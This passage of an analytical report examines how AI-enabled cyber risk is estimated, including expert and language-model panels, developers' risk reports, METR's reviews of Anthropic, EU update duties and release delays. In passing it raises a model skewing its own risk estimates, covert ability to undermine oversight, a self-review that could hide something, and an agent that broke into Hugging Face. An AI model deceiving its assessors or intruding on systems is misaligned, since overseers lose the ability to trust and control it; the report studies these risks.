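Here pᵢ is the chance of completing step i after completing the previous one. An attack succeeds only if every step does.

Human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine took part. The scenario had ten factors with five benchmark levels each, so every expert had to answer 50 questions. Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and the expert's reasons. There were two rounds, and according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts completed both in their own time because there were so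 many estimates to make. Between the rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters.

The scenario took eight weeks, long enough for about two new flagship models at the recent pace, and cost about $10,000.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. One expert apparently ignored the estimate without AI and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for all five levels. Some experts hardly adjusted their ranges even when their estimates were far from the group average, which arguably should have made them less certain.

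SaferAI combines the experts' answers with the same kind of simulation the Montserrat analysts used, but takes all the values in each run from one randomly chosen expert. If each run mixed answers from different experts, consistently optimistic and pessimistic views would partly cancel out and the result would look too certain.

This does not capture all the links between factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that most current risk models treat the factors as independent. But an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at others too. Suppose each of three steps is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of success. If the steps vary independently, the average chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If all three chances are high or low together, the average is (0.2³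 + 0.6³)/2, or 11.2%. Assuming independence would understate the risk in this case by about 43%. Estimating the links takes a lot of work, however, since ten factors have 45 pairs.

### Assessing a new model in a day

In this invented example, an attack has three steps. Experts have estimated every factor for an attack without AI, with a model that solves 40% of a benchmark, and with a model that solves 80%.

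| | Without AI | Score of 40% | Score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Chance of completing step 1 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of completing step 2 after step 1 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance of completing step 3 after step 2 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Successful attacks per year | 80 | 150 | 600 |
| Yearly loss at $100,000 per success | $8 million | $15 million | $60 million |

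A developer then releases a model that scores 60%. Taking the midpoint between the last two columns for each factor gives 3,250 attempts and chances of 32.5%, 67.5% and 45%, which works out to about 321 successful attacks and a yearly loss of $32 million. If the benchmark is already set up, running it may take a few hours and the calculation a few minutes, so the analyst could have a result the same day without asking the experts anything.

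A developer deciding whether to release the model should compare this loss with the loss from the best model that attackers can already use. If that model scores 40%, the new one adds $17 million a year in losses. The table, like SaferAI's scenarios, assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the new model. If safeguards kept it from three quarters of the attackers, and they could still use the old model, the increase would be roughly $4 million a year.

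### When the table stops working

Suppose the next model solves every task in the benchmark. The experts gave no estimates for scores above 80%, so the analyst has to extrapolate. Extending the rise from $15 million to $60 million in a straight line gives $83 million at a score of 100%. Extending it at a constant growth rate gives $120 million. The experts' answers provide no basis for choosing between the two methods.

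SaferAI avoided this problem by asking about models that could solve all the tasks, but more capable models would also score 100% and receive the same risk estimate. The best Cybench score rose from about 20% in February 2025 to 55% in October. At that pace, a model would solve every task by about August 2026, eight months after the nine-scenario study came out. Organizers can add a harder level, but each expert then has to answer ten more questions per scenario, which adds a fifth to the original work.

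The risk can also rise through an ability the benchmark doesn't measure. If the model that scores 60% were also unusually good at deceiving people, and this doubled the chance of completing step 1, the loss would double to $64 million without any change in the score. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for deception, so they used the two technical ones. Yet of their nine scenarios, phishing showed the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025.

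Even the estimates for attacks without AI go out of date. Criminals change their methods, ransom payments vary from year to year, and companies improve their defenses, which SaferAI's scenarios hold constant. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, it will also be harder to find out how often attacks would succeed without it.

Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at the workshop that estimates should be updated in response to important new evidence, rather than only on a schedule. Such evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption. They suggest keeping a list of the assumptions behind each estimate. An analyst could check this list on the day a model is released and revisit only the affected factors. This seems practical, but someone has to maintain the list, and the participants doubted that the small field of AI risk modeling had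 the resources to keep up.

### Asking about the damage directly

Experts could instead skip the steps and estimate the total damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organization GovAI, describes a survey in which respondents estimated the effects of a specific ability instead of a benchmark score. The median respondent thought that if the ability to make such worms became widely available, the probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 would roughly triple. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

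An expert who estimates total damage directly can account for reactions that a fixed chain of steps leaves out. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will try them, and companies that lose a lot of money will spend more on defense. However, it is hard to check how the expert accounted for these reactions.

Supporters of the step-by-step approach reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and that the steps show where experts disagree. The steps also show defenders which part of an attack AI helps most. These are good reasons to keep the steps, but organizers could also ask experts, at little cost, to estimate total damage at each benchmark level. A large difference between these direct estimates and the totals calculated from the steps would suggest that the model leaves something out.

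### Language models as substitute experts

SaferAI used a human panel for the first of its nine scenarios. At the same rate, human panels for all nine would have cost about $90,000. For the remaining eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran this AI panel on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of the human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both SaferAI studies with other language models. Fritz coauthored the nine-scenario study, so this was not a fully independent check.

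| Estimates compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Probabilities in the ransomware scenario, AI and human panels | 6% on average, at most 15% |
| Quantities in the ransomware scenario, AI and human panels | AI estimates often lower, by up to 70% |
| Pilot, GPT-5.1 and the first human group | 5.0 percentage points |
| Pilot, Claude Opus 4.1 and the first human group | 12.8 percentage points |
| Pilot, the two human groups | 16.6 percentage points |

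In the pilot, both AI panels were closer to the first human group than the second human group was. This is encouraging, but it partly reflects how much the humans disagreed.

For the complete ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI panel's, because errors in the quantities multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 54% too low, the total is about a tenth of what it should be, even if every probability is right.

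The AI panel sometimes estimated a lower risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, even though its instructions stated that this model could also solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, its estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 had made attacks less harmful. It reasoned that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down, but part of the estimated decrease came from the way it stated its uncertainty.

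SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b as

(a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose the minimum, most likely and maximum values without AI are 1, 2 and 21, which gives a PERT mean of 5. A language model estimates 1, 3 and 7 with AI, which gives a PERT mean of 3.3. The most likely value has risen by half, but the mean has fallen by a third because the language model left out the high values. An analyst who looks only at the mean would conclude that AI reduces the risk.

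### What reruns can and can't fix

When panelists misread a question, organizers can reword it and ask again, which is much easier with an AI panel than with human experts. In one part of the ransomware scenario, the materials gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when a victim pays, but most of the AI panelists started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The pilot showed that humans misread questions too.

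Lorenz and Fritz also used an AI panel to repeat an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then gave the panel measurements published after the original study. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Members of a standing panel might anchor on their earlier answers, but the AI panelists could not because they did not see theirs. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

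However, a panel of AI experts is less diverse than it looks. After the panelists had seen each other's reasoning, different characters played by the same language model gave answers only 0.5 percentage points apart on average. The same character played by different language models differed by 4.4 points. If every panelist's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k panelists is as accurate as the average of

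k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), five panelists are worth 1.09 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.11. Adding characters therefore achieves almost nothing. Adding other language models helps more, though they learn from much of the same text and probably share some errors.

Lorenz and Fritz also had language models predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the scores of other systems. The predictions of the two leading models were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points and correlated strongly with the real scores. But the task mostly tests whether a language model knows which AI systems are better. When the researchers hid the system and benchmark names, the correlation turned slightly negative on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred for systems that outperformed all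 those in the materials, as new flagship models often will. The AI panelists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI forecasts of ordinary events have improved quickly. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably done so by July 2026. The institute could not reject the hypothesis that entries from Cassi AI and xAI were as accurate as superforecasters, and it considered the results more consistent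 with parity than with AI being better.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the ranking behind such claims includes only questions about data series, which especially suit AI. On questions from prediction markets, superforecasters still led the best AI system in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the human forecasts date from 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with forecasts that people cannot update. Both objections are reasonable, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

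A contest with live human competitors on the forecasting site Metaculus supports the claim that the gap between human and AI forecasters has nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. But a team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so organizers need a way to pick the good ones. They can do this when the outcomes of the forecast events are soon known.

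Estimates of cyber risk are harder to check because nobody can observe the true probability that a given type of attacker completes a given step with a model of a given ability. A single attack is compatible with many probabilities. As with human forecasters, a good record on other questions is only weak evidence that these estimates are accurate.

### Who answers for the estimates

Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks to work on a single problem. An AI panel can answer thousands of questions for much less money and repeat the work after every model release. Murray and colleagues argue that AI forecasters only need to match human experts to be useful, because the savings would allow far more estimates. Their argument holds if the AI forecasters' errors are comparable to the experts', but extra estimates would not help if they all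 understated the number of attackers.

Accountability is also less clear when a language model makes the estimates. It can produce reasons for them, but someone else has to take responsibility, whereas a human expert can defend an estimate before a regulator and has a reputation to lose. A specialist who only checks the model's estimates for implausible values may anchor on them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may distrust AI estimates even if they are accurate.

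They also warn of "epistemic circularity", because the systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as those causing it. A capable model might recognize that its answers will affect how people treat AI and skew them accordingly. The comparisons here show no sign of this, and a simpler explanation for the low estimates is that the models resemble the more conservative human experts. Organizers can reduce the danger by using models from several developers and excluding those of the company under assessment, but they can't remove it completely while the answers are impossible to check.

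Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is often no estimate, because few people know both cybersecurity and AI well. They also argue that published numbers let critics point to the exact factor they dispute, which is harder to do with a vague description of a risk. Even so, SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions and sees more value in comparisons, such as which defenses to improve first. A ranking can still be correct when the dollar figures are too inaccurate to use, as long as the errors affect all the options about equally.

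A mixed panel would address the largest known error. Human experts could estimate the three quantities in each of the eight remaining scenarios, while language models estimate the probabilities. With five benchmark levels, this would take 120 expert questions instead of about 400 and, at the rate of the first scenario, cost about $24,000 instead of $80,000.

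## How risk is judged at release today: developers' risk reports and outside review

AI developers release their models without waiting for the expert studies described so far. Their own staff test the models and write down why they consider the risk acceptable, and outsiders check some of this work. For example, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's periodic risk reports and published its objections.

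### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's safety policy has required a risk report every three to six months since version 3.0. Anthropic's own staff write the reports. The second report appeared on August 14, 2026, and covers February to July in 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its data cut-off was July 15, nine days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so the report came out without covering the company's newest flagship model. Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe the tests of a single model.

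Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states most of its conclusions in words. It says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without detection, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". The report divides the total harm from misalignment into parts and treats each part as a product of factors, much as SaferAI does with the steps of a cyberattack. But it rates most of the factors in words, so the products can't be calculated.

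Suppose a report rates three factors "low" and the risk is their product. A reader could correctly take "low" to mean 5% and get 0.0125%, or take it to mean 30% and get 2.7%, 216 times as much. Changes in a rating over time are just as hard to interpret. As ai.rud.is notes, the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which could mean that the risk grew by half or by a factor of ten.

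The section on automated research relies more on numbers. It covers the danger that AI speeds up AI development too much for people to keep control. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this danger, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause.

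Outside review of the reports is mostly optional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it only if the model was both "highly capable", a very high bar, and the subject of a significantly redacted report. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, had to approve a report if the decision to go ahead relied partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

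The August report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment. This costs almost nothing and may catch inconsistencies, but it would be little help if Claude were hiding something.

### METR's reviews

METR's reviews have taken about as long as a developer takes to release a new flagship model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The next table shows the delays for later reviews.

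| Anthropic's document | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 11, 2026 | March 12 | 29 days |
| February 2026 risk report, automated research | May 8 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| August 2026 risk report, misalignment | October 20 | 67 days |
| August 2026 risk report, automated research | November 5 | 83 days |

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. This is a sensible way to keep a slow review useful for longer, provided someone checks whether each new model falls within that scope.

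The May review was the most critical. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Outside experts could have pointed out most of these problems in an afternoon if they had seen the survey before Anthropic sent it out. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 by the time METR published its objections.

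The reviews also differ in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more material for its review of the section on automated research.

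### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

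Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 138 person-days. At the $1,500 a day used for the seismic workshops, this would cost just over $200,000, close to the cost of the US Environmental Protection Agency's cheapest elicitation. METR published the results a week after the work ended, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days later.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index:

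| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and statistical method, so it understates METR's overall uncertainty. METR thought the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

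METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

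Staff told Anthropic in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the figure fits. In Cotra's model, progress depends on computing power and on better software. If they contribute c and s to the growth rate and only software speeds up, doubling the total requires software to improve k times as fast, where

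c + ks = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s.

If the two contribute equally, k is 3. If software contributes twice as much, k is 2.5. Cotra then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments, so the speed-up in labor has to be k². Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes k to be between 2 and 3, which gives a speed-up of 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find. The match with the poll doesn't prove much, because small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot.

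### The public and the private number

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

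METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but METR thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR is right that the public wording understated the acceleration. The wording was literally compatible with a figure of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that Anthropic's own estimate was so close to the threshold. A formal elicitation would have largely avoided this problem by requiring a median and a range.

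Anthropic said on November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's statement is also less precise than one from a formal elicitation would be. METR gave no probability that the true figure lies between 1.3 and 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls that range a confidence interval, though METR did not. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. The team was small enough that METR could have printed each member's median and 90% range in a short table.

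### What outsiders could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous to publish. But secrecy also benefits a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

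METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

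METR called the February evidence inadequate and criticized the public wording in August, so the charge that it is too friendly doesn't fit its record very well. Its lack of authority is the more serious weakness. METR concedes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not depend on PG&E's invitation for access to Diablo Canyon.

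### Update duties in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but it comes closer to a regulator's timetable. Its safety chapter requires developers that sign to give the EU's AI Office a report on any model that could pose systemic risks by the time the model goes on the market. A developer can have up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

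The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reasons include a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident, or new findings that undermine the earlier tests. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. For example, it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

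At the recent median of 70 days between releases, a developer would replace its flagship model about twice before the first six-month update was due, so most of the protection comes from the report on each new model and from the event triggers. These triggers are a good feature because they don't depend on the calendar, and they resemble the rules for updating seismic studies.

The Code lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information about a risk, but it doesn't require a formal elicitation. Developers have to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words.

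### How long outside testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside testers only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month.

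The longer engagements of 2026 have mostly examined companies instead of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, over a one-month assessment window. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found some. The engagement at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks.

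In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, that they get company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Evaluators already inside the company don't have to learn about it again for each model, so the number of days they have before a release matters less. But six people can't study every risk, and even an evaluator who knows the company well may need weeks to find out what a new model can do.

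### How these processes compare with a formal study

| Feature | Anthropic's risk report | METR's acceleration assessment | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined roles | Staff write it; the board and trust have set powers | METR controlled the method, Anthropic the evidence | The developer writes it; the AI Office receives it |
| Independent experts | As reviewers, for some sections | Yes, with access at Anthropic's discretion | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
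| Stated probabilities | Mostly words | Ranges for the rate of progress, without a probability for the overall range | Optional |
| Recorded disagreement | In METR's separate reviews | Noted, but not member by member | Through any outside evaluators' reports |
| Review throughout | Mostly afterward | No panel like that of a seismic study | The AI Office reads the finished report |

The missing probabilities would be the cheapest omission to fix. Anthropic could ask ten people, half of them from outside, to write down a low, middle and high value for each main claim before they discuss it. If the August report has 20 such claims and each takes a person 15 minutes, this would take 50 hours in total and cost about $9,400 at the usual rate. The experts could also answer a few calibration questions, such as predicting the scores of a model still in training. This would still fall well short of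 a formal elicitation, since nobody would have spent months defining the questions, but readers could at least see who disagreed and by how much.

Review throughout the process is harder to arrange, but the METR team inside Anthropic could already provide it. The team could comment on the plan for the next risk report, the staff survey and the draft, as the reviewers of a seismic study do. Different people should then write the final outside review, so that no one judges work they helped to shape.

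### Whether releases could wait

Developers choose the release dates that this report has so far taken as given. A law or an agreement could require a study before an AI model is released, just as Yucca Mountain needed a license before it could accept nuclear waste.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can hold a model back. On August 7, 2026, it paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On August 18 it announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, X-Risk Daily reported that week. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing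 frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

These delays were short, however. GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after the August pause, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 75 days after that, which is close to the normal gap between flagships. OpenAI also acted on its own tests, which take far less time than an expert study. Its example suggests that a wait of several weeks is realistic, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer would wait 13 to 18 months, the shortest plausible time for a Level 3 study.

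The most common objection to delaying a release is competition. If one of the three largest developers held back its models for 15 months, the other two would release about 12 flagships in that time at the recent pace. Attackers could use those instead, so the delay would improve safety little, and the cautious developer would lose its customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this reasoning in its provision for marginal risk and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

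But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose each new flagship model adds $5 million a year to the expected losses from the best model already available. No single release looks worth stopping, but 12 releases raise expected losses by $60 million a year. The argument supports a rule that applies to every developer, as nuclear licensing does, much more strongly than it supports going ahead without any rule.

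Holding back a release also doesn't address the risks from a model that the developer already uses internally. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Anthropic's most capable model in July, which the August report calls Model 2, was available only inside the company. OpenAI was still testing the agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month. For risks like these, the assessment has to come before internal use. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use, so the company already has a stage at which it could hold a model back.

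How much a review would delay releases depends a lot on how developers organize it. If reviewers began only after a model was finished and the developer stopped work in the meantime, an 11-week review would roughly double the time between flagships. If the developer kept working on later models, it could still release one every 70 days, but each would be 11 weeks older at release. With scores on Epoch's index rising 14 points a year, that delay equals about 3 points. With a 15-month study for each model, the lag would be 17.5 points, and the developer would need six or seven studies running at once, compared with one or two for the 11-week review. There are probably not enough experts for six or seven.

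Delay also postpones the benefits of a model, such as better medical advice or faster repair of software flaws. If these are worth c a month and a study of T months has a probability q of preventing a loss L, waiting is worthwhile when

qL > cT.

If a model's release brought benefits of $100 million a month (an invented figure), delaying it for a two-and-a-half-month review would cost $250 million. If the review had a 1% chance of preventing a loss, that loss would have to exceed $25 billion to justify the delay. A 15-month study with the same chance would be justified only by a loss above $150 billion, while for a $25 billion loss it would need a chance of more than 6%. A developer making this calculation for itself will count all of its lost revenue but only the part of the damage it would have to pay for, so it will tend to wait less time than the public would want.
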